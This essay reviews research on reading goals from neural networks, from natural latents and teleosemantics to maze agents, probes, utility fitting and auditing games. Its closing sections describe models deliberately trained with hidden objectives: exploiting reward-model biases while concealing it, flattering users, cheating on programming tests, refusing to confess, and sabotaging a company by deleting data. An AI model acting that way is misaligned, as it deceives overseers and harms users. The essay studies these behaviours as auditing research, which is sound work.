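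In their main theorem, Alice assumes only that Bob makes the same predictions as she does and that his latent also mediates between the batches. She can then be certain that her latent can be calculated from his if hers is natural, but not otherwise.

If Alice's latent is natural, each batch contains all the information about it, so the batches share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything the batches share, so it must contain that information too. In the other direction, Bob could use the whole first batch or the whole second batch as his latent, since either one trivially mediates. Alice's latent can be calculated from either choice only if each batch contains all the information about it, which is the redundancy condition.

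If the theorem's conditions hold approximately, so does its conclusion. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the second batch leaves her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

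*Natural Latents* assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly in their predictions. An earlier essay from the same line of research, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, shows that their latents can differ greatly when they agree only approximately. Suppose a cable carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output matches the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, yet Alice's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message and Bob's contains nothing. One commenter replied that two such observers do live in very different worlds, but that people and language models probably don't.

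### Whether a network's goal must be natural to us

The theorem gives some reason to expect that a network which predicts the world well will have information about temperature, or about where the cheese is, but less reason to expect that we can express the network's objective. It guarantees that Bob's model contains the information in Alice's natural latent, but Bob's model may contain much else. For example, if Bob uses the whole first batch of rolls as his latent, Alice can recover the die's bias from it. But Bob's goal might concern the seventeenth roll, and someone who knew only the bias could not state that goal.

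A shared concept also does not determine the network's objective. Any two natural latents for the same observations carry the same information, but so do temperature and its negative. The theorem therefore cannot show whether a network's objective is to make a room warmer or colder.

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and researchers have found representations of many human concepts in neural networks. But today's networks learn largely from text and pictures that people made, so part of the agreement may come from that data.

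Lewis would presume that a network's goal was natural unless there was positive evidence against it, but he would not require it to be. For a fully known network, the mechanism can often provide that evidence. A network that followed quus rather than addition would need to respond differently to numbers above some limit, and an observer could trace how it did so. The presumption matters most when two objectives fit the same mechanism equally well. In that case, it excludes the more contrived objective without providing any evidence that the network lacks it.

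### Four choices behind a goal

Abel and colleagues would treat a preference for natural properties as one more part of an observer's frame. They start from a definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each condition depends on a choice the observer makes.

| Condition | What the observer chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | A person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the world |
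| It is the source of its own actions | Which causal variables to include | A bird flaps its own wings, but a wrecking ball makes a wall fall |
| It has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill |
| It adapts its behaviour to its goal | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but its rule never changes |

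Abel and colleagues' main example for goals is a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20° whatever happens. An observer can still describe it as having the goal "set the temperature to 20°". Likewise, a rock may have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To call these goals meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction. Abel and colleagues conclude that, for nearly any system with inputs and outputs, whether it is meaningfully goal-directed depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary".

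They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

The claim that goals are relative to a frame is much easier to accept than the claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where a quantity can be relative without being a matter of taste. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, a simple rule converts one into the other, and both frames give the same time for the passenger's arrival at the dining car. Nobody has a comparable rule for converting a goal in one frame into a goal in another. Until someone finds one, the comparison with physics shows only that relative goals could be objective facts.

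Abel and colleagues may also be using "arbitrary" in a weak sense. They say that most agents have many *plausible* boundaries, and they ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. If some boundaries are implausible and some principles indefensible, the choice is not entirely free. *Natural Latents* also leaves observers a choice, because its theorem can determine which latent two observers must share only after they have agreed which parts of the world to compare.

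### What a mechanism is there to do

People call the thermostat broken because they know why someone made it. *Teleosemantic* theories apply this idea to minds. They hold that what an inner state represents depends on its function, which is usually the effect for which natural selection or learning favoured states of that type. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it.

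A system's history settles which objective it pursues when a description of its mechanism does not. For example, the history of the calculator with the worn contact shows that it is a broken adding machine.

The philosopher David Papineau applies the idea directly to desires, holding that a desire is for whatever effect led past selection to favour it. A desire for food is for food because such desires made our ancestors eat. One objection is that people often want things that did not help anyone survive. They may want sex without wanting babies, although the babies may be what mattered to evolution. Another objection is that a new desire, such as wanting to dance around a magnolia tree while wearing carrots for horns, has no history of selection. Papineau can reply that such desires combine older concepts that do have such a history.

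### Flies, food or small dark things

Teleosemantic theories differ on what a state represents, even when its complete history is known. The standard example is a frog, which flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its natural surroundings, such things are usually flies. The theories differ on whether the state in the frog's brain represents a fly or only something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a drifting speck of soot has made a mistake only if the state represents a fly.

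Jerry Fodor argued that evolution cannot settle this. If flies and small dark moving things always occur together, snapping at one is just as useful to a frog as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, and that two properties can occur together when only one of them made a difference. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, for example, but only the pumping helped animals survive. In the frog's case, however, several properties made a difference. The frog's ancestors survived partly because they responded to small dark moving things and caught food by doing so.

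Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander choose different links in this chain. Millikan asks what had to be true for the systems that *use* the representation to do their job. The prey-catching system fed the frog only when food was present, so the state represents frog food, and snapping at soot is a mistake. Neander asks what the visual system was selected to respond to. That system cannot detect nutrition, so selection could not have favoured it for responding to nutrition. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. On this view, the frog does not misrepresent the soot, but a frog with brain damage misrepresents an experimenter's hand when it tries to catch it.

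Fred Dretske raised a similar problem about bacteria that live in water and die in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them point towards magnetic north, which leads them down to mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Either the magnets misrepresented where the safe mud is, or the magnets correctly indicated the local magnetic field and the bacteria were unlucky. Dretske thought the magnets' function alone did not determine which description is correct.

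Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, bring the dispute closer to objectives. Some kimu acquire a mutation that lets them see red and enjoy it. Every morning they climb a hill to look at red things, and so avoid predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the predators. Pietroski thinks these kimu obviously want to see red, since they would happily walk into a crowd of predators to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts her theory's opposing conclusion that their inner state represents fewer predators in the direction of the red things. Neander's theory implies that it represents red, as Pietroski thinks.

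### A replica with no past

In Donald Davidson's best-known example, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical replica of Davidson that lacks his history. This "Swampman" moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless held that the replica means nothing by its sounds and has no thoughts, because it has never encountered anything to think about.

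Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes a similar example of her own from 1984 and accepts the same conclusion for a different reason. Davidson was concerned with the replica's lack of personal experience, while Millikan is more concerned with its lack of evolutionary ancestors. Without them, she argues, its organs work properly or improperly only relative to an observer's interests, so if its brain would make good soup, that is as much the brain's function as thinking is.

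Many people find this conclusion hard to believe. Defenders compare their theory with the discovery that water is H₂O. A liquid could look and taste like water without being water, so a replica could likewise seem to have desires without having any. This reply shows that the conclusion is coherent, but it persuades only those who already have good reasons to think that history is the underlying nature of desire.

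Some teleosemantic theories rely less on history. A revised edition of *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Bence Nanay's version, in which a trait's function is roughly whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman could then have functions from the start. The theory is hard to apply to a neural network, which has no fitness unless someone decides what counts as its survival or success.

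### Identical weights, different training

Ordinary training can produce two identical networks with different histories. Suppose two developers train agents to move through mazes in which cheese is always the only yellow thing. They use the same starting weights, mazes and random numbers. One developer's program gives a reward when the agent reaches cheese, and the other's gives a reward when it reaches something yellow. Because both programs always give the reward at the same moment, training makes the same changes to both networks, and they end up with identical weights.

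The two networks will do the same thing if each is put in a maze with white cheese and a lemon. Suppose both go to the lemon. If an objective is what the training rewarded, the network trained on cheese has made a mistake and the one trained on yellow things has succeeded. Rajcic and Søgaard's identical mice had different goals because they were in different mazes, but these networks differ only in their training history.

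Accepting this verdict means giving up the claim that a mechanism fixes its objective, since the two networks share a mechanism but have different objectives. The verdict is not absurd, because a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery can be physically identical, and only their histories make one of them money. But the difference between the networks could never affect what either does, so anyone trying to predict them could ignore it. It would still matter to someone who wanted to know which developer had a faulty product.

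Others will say that the two networks must have the same objective because they are the same in every present respect. On this view, training history is only evidence about the objective, which can help a researcher who has not finished studying the weights. But if the present mechanism is compatible with two objectives, and history cannot make either one correct, then learning the history will not settle which objective the network has.

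Different teleosemantic theories can lead to different conclusions. Suppose these networks detect only colour. Under Neander's approach, training could not have selected either for responding to cheese as such, so both respond to yellow things, just as the kimu respond to red. Under Millikan's, the relevant fact is what had to be present for the agent to earn its reward, which was cheese in one case and a yellow thing in the other.

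A network that got these same weights from a random number generator would be closer to Swampman. It would also go to the lemon, but on a strictly historical theory it would have no objective. It is also unclear whether ordinary training counts as selection, because it adjusts a single network rather than choosing among many. Most teleosemantic theorists allow functions to come from learning as well as evolution, which suggests that training could count.

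### When the reward and the learned goal differ

Training history also seems to give the wrong answer for some networks that researchers have tested after training. The CoinRun agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, but it ran past the coin when researchers moved it. Hubinger and colleagues' distinction between the criterion used in training and a mesa-objective allows for such cases. If a network's objective were by definition whatever its training rewarded, the two could not differ, and the agent would be a coin-seeker that malfunctions in almost every new level.

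A defender of the historical approach can avoid this by choosing an earlier link in the causal chain. Moving right led the agent to the coin, and the coin led to the reward, so training favoured both moving right and reaching the coin. The frog example has the same problem, and a complete record of the training would not solve it, because the record would contain every link. Tests with the coin in a new place favour "move right", but they are evidence about the agent's present dispositions rather than its past.

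## What attempts to read goals from networks have found

Tests on the CoinRun agent show which way it runs, and its weights and activations might show why. Several groups have looked for goals inside networks or inferred them from thousands of the networks' choices. Their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that a network represents some target, that this representation steers its behavior, and that the target is what the network pursues.

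If a mouse is afraid of cats, an experimenter might work out from its brain activity where it thinks a cat is, and altering that activity might change the mouse's path. The mouse's representation of the cat would then affect where it goes, even though the mouse is not trying to reach the cat.

### The cheese channels

Langosco and colleagues, who tested the CoinRun agent, also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. During one network's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, this network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined what determined where it went.

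Mini and colleagues began with the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a fork. Always guessing that the network would go to the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. They concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the context affects which one it pursues.

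A single goal could also make choices depend on distance. Someone who values both bread and an early night will go to a nearby bakery but not a distant one, and their goals are the same in both cases. The better evidence for Mini and colleagues' reading is that straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. An agent weighing cheese against effort should care only about steps. But an observer could call this a bias in how the network estimates effort, so the number of goals depends on what counts as a mistake. Mini and colleagues also chose the cheese and the corner as candidate goals before they looked, and in some mazes the network went to neither.

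They then examined the network's activations, which about halfway through the network form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they copied the 11 channels from a run in one maze into a run in another. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes. The move also changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels carry some other information that affects the choice.

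In a simpler edit, Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, in one of these channels, to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that the activation corresponded to. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways that nobody has found.

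These results are good evidence that the network represents the position of the cheese and that this representation steers the network. Whether they reveal a goal is less clear. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) described a channel as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese in an earlier post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. A reader asked in the comments why they described it that way, when the channel might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the agent to a place, including the part that locates the cheese. The channel fits that definition, but the definition does not distinguish wanting something from knowing where it is.

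In the same post, Turner and colleagues subtracted a fixed pattern, the "cheese vector", from the network's activations, and the agent then ignored the cheese. This result is similarly ambiguous, because the edit may have removed either the goal of reaching the cheese or the ability to detect it. If changing a component stopped the agent from approaching the cheese while the network still detected it, that component would be a better candidate for the goal. Turner and colleagues said they did not yet understand how the rest of the network used any of the 11 channels.

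### A goal stated in the prompt

Researchers can give a language model a goal in words and then look for that goal in its activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a grid in which text symbols marked walls, open squares, the model's position and a goal. They instructed the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model could see the whole grid and chose one move at a time.

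The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 78.7% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model also handled a locked door well, first fetching the key and then going through the door to the goal.

A key that opened nothing distracted the model more. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed over a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. But the prompt also explained that keys open doors, so the model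 may instead have been pursuing only the goal in the prompt, with a false belief that it needed the key.

Arghal and colleagues investigated the model's beliefs by training probes to predict what was in each square of the grid, using activations from just before the model began its written reasoning. On grids 11 squares wide, the best probe classified 75.7% of squares correctly. A linear probe classified only 39.1% correctly, so the information was not in a simple form. The decoded maps usually marked the goal's true square as a goal, but also marked neighbouring squares as goals.

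Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's mistakes would have been correct moves on the decoded map. For each move, they took the most likely positions of the agent and the goal from that map and worked out the best moves on it. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. They take this to mean that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

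The idea is sensible because it judges an agent by what it believes. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a mistaken move would fit an imprecise map by chance. In an open grid with the goal up and to the right, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so a small error in the map can easily make a wrong move look right. The model's moves were also optimal more often on the real grid (about 87% on average) than on the decoded map (82.5%). An accurate map of the model's beliefs should predict its moves at least as well as the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to their choice of a single goal square when the map was uncertain. Allowing several candidate squares did raise the match rate above the real grid's, but it also gave each move more chances to count as correct.

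They also tried to change the model's moves by taking pairs of grids that called for different moves and copying activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer's activations, at any of three depths, never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had found the map. Copying every layer at once could change it. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to showing it another grid, so this doesn't show which part of the network matters.

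A probe can therefore find information in a place where editing doesn't change the model's choice. The model may have had other copies of the map, or the probe may have assembled the map from pieces of information that the model never combines. Barez and colleagues urge similar caution about what researchers can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

Arghal and colleagues took the goal from the prompt and measured how well GPT-OSS-20B's moves and activations fitted it. They did not test whether the model's own objective was to reach the goal square. A model trying to please the user, or to give the answer that training had rewarded, would also head for that square. They trained their probes on grids where they knew the goal's position, so the probes could not have found a goal they had not labelled.

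### Two tasks and a thousand networks

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read a network's task from its raw weights, and failed. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clusters of points, but the clusters' positions and spreads differed between tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard then trained linear and non-linear probes to identify each network's task from its weights. Once they had enough networks for a fair test, neither kind of probe did better than guessing.

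They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly and that most pairs of goals cannot be told apart in this way. They acknowledge that how the probes learn could be to blame, but they think the failure of both kinds of probe suggests a deeper cause.

The experiment cannot support such a general conclusion. Someone with the weights could run each network on points from both tasks. If the network sorted only one set correctly, that would identify its task. If it sorted both, it could do either task, and its weights might contain nothing further to find. The probes failed to extract information that is easy to get by running the network.

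One possible reason is that different weights can have the same effect. A network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output as one that multiplies it by −2 and then by −3. A probe that receives the separate weights has to learn that only their product matters, and a thousand examples may not be enough to learn such rules for a whole network. It is also doubtful whether these networks have goals, since they sort points into two groups and the experiment treats the task each was trained on as its goal.

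Rajcic and Søgaard's wider case rests on three arguments, and the experiment bears on only one of them.

| Argument | What it claims | Bearing of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Similar goals are hard to tell apart | None, since the two tasks were plainly different |
| Multiple realizability | Different systems can implement the same goal differently | Some, since networks with the same task had weights with no pattern the probes could learn |
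| Externalism | Part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is on her way to Venus without knowing it | None, since the probes failed to find even what was inside |

They also cite research on mice that seems to matter more to their position than the experiment does. Neuroscientists found that mice encode their progress through a task in a way that carries over to different destinations. If so, an animal can reliably reach a goal without explicitly representing it, and a search for that representation would fail even though the animal's behaviour was plainly goal-directed.

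Rajcic and Søgaard were partly responding to Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who had trained classifiers on networks' activations to detect whether a network was goal-directed at all. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the classifiers' examples came from sparse training, which gives feedback only on rare outcomes such as reaching the end of a maze, and dense training, which gives feedback much more often. Xu and Rivera treated sparse training as the sign that a network was goal-directed.

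A classifier that succeeds on such examples has learned to recognise a kind of training, but whether it also recognises goals depends on the assumption behind the labels, and measuring its accuracy doesn't test that assumption. The assumption is doubtful because adding a shaping reward to every step for the robot in the two-room flat makes its feedback denser but leaves the same policies optimal.

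### Utilities behind a model's choices

Researchers can ask a language model to compare many outcomes and check whether its answers fit a utility function, instead of looking for one target. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

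They assumed that each outcome has a utility that varies at random around some average, and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ and σ² are the average and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit all the answers.

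Larger models fitted this formula better. The largest had circular preferences, such as *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations, and were more accurate in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

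The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These trade-offs come from curves fitted to many answers, on which each doubling of the number of lives adds the same utility. If someone asked the model directly, its answer might contradict these preferences.

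Critics have questioned whether the models were responding to the choices the researchers intended. The prompt presents each option as an observation about the world, so a model could treat "one person is saved" as news rather than as a decision about who dies. A reader reran part of the study with GPT-4o and included the deaths in each option, for example that one person is saved and five die, or that five are saved and one dies. The model's preferences among nations and religions became much weaker.

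Another criticism is that the order of the options sometimes affected the answer more than their content did. When both orders are combined, a model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time, so the formula scores it as indifferent. That assumption may be right, since people who don't care also have to pick something, but the answers alone do not show whether a model is indifferent or has ignored the question.

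The probe results are also weaker evidence than they seem. A larger model has more activations for a probe to use, and Mazeika and colleagues report the most accurate layer for each model, so probe accuracy might improve somewhat with size for almost any property. And since they trained the probes on utilities already fitted to the model's answers, a successful probe shows that the activations contain information about which answer the model will give, but not that the model uses stored utilities to decide.

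*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) avoids having to guess how utilities lead to choices. When a model must answer with a single token, it computes a score for each possible token and turns the scores into probabilities. It does this with the same exponential formula that researchers often assume for agents whose choices are partly random, and that economists have used since the 1970s to describe how people choose, with utilities in place of scores. The study therefore treats a model's scores as its utilities. To check the method, the researchers trained an open model to have a known attitude to risk, at two different levels, and accurately recovered both from choices that the model had not seen in training.

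This demonstrates that the method can recover a utility function when one exists. But the formula applies to every question with lettered answers. If someone asks a model which of two cities is the capital of France, the letter next to Paris will get the higher score, and nobody would say that the model prefers Paris. The researcher still has to decide which scores reflect preferences and which reflect beliefs.

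### Whether a preferred outcome motivates a model

A utility function that predicts a model's answers to questionnaires may predict little of what the model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and these predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other.

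A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of writing blind. Zhou and Ackerman used the same panel to compare other changes to the prompt.

| Comparison | Side counted | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% |
| Plea for the best possible work or no plea | Plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" or "a skilled essayist" | World-class | 61.2% |
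| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% |

Promising a model an outcome it preferred made no detectable difference to its writing, overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A plea for effort clearly improved the writing in 25 of them, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a questionnaire are not evidence that a model will work for what it prefers.

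A defender of the fitted utilities could say that the models did not believe in the sponsor. The models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, which is some evidence against this. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to refuse, so merely mentioning such a cause may have made the writing worse. They also report that Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. The preferences seem to guide some kinds of answer without acting as goals that a model pursues by whatever means it has.

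Like the test with rats that no longer want the food, this experiment changes the value of an outcome and measures whether effort changes. It is a harder and more informative test of a proposed goal than checking whether the goal predicts more answers of the same kind.

### Audits with a known answer

Nobody knew the real goals, if any, of the models Zhou and Ackerman tested. In an auditing game, researchers try to avoid this problem by giving a model a goal first. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

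*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The result is therefore weaker evidence that goals can be read from a mechanism, because the training data are part of a network's history, not its weights.

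In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model for others to test. *AuditBench* contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught half the models with example conversations and half with invented documents that described the behaviour, then trained them all not to confess.

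The auditor was an AI agent that could talk to a model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and another model judged whether any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
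| A second model writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Editing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that read or edited activations raised the auditor's success rate on some models and lowered it on others. One of these, which breaks activations into recognisable features, raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 for a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The features pointed to regulation, and the auditor then found the bias by asking the model about regulation. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% for the hardest models, which had been trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

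Some of this failure came from the auditor, who did not form the right hypothesis even when the tools had supplied relevant information. In one case, a tool found features about programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

The organisers can score the auditors because they know the answer in advance, but they may claim more than they know when they describe the behaviour. One of the 14 behaviours is that the model "secretly wants" users to become attached to it and steers conversations accordingly. Training can reward the steering, but the claim that the model wants attachment is the organisers' interpretation. A model with a habit of asking personal questions and a model with a plan to create attachment could both produce the example conversations, and an auditor who guessed "it tries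 to make users attached" would be marked correct in either case. Smith and colleagues' warning about motives and reflexes therefore applies to the organisers' descriptions as well as to the auditors' guesses.

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic ran a blind game with three versions of an internal model that they had trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making unwanted changes to code. The models did this mainly when people used them inside Anthropic. This pattern could come from an aim to harm the company or from habits that internal use triggers, and either would count as sabotage. A game could do more to separate these explanations if its organisers trained a model on one way of achieving an objective, blocked that way and checked whether the model found another.

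Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its representations, but an objective that emerged over the whole of training could be spread much more widely. An auditor who thought they had found such an objective would have no known answer to check it against.
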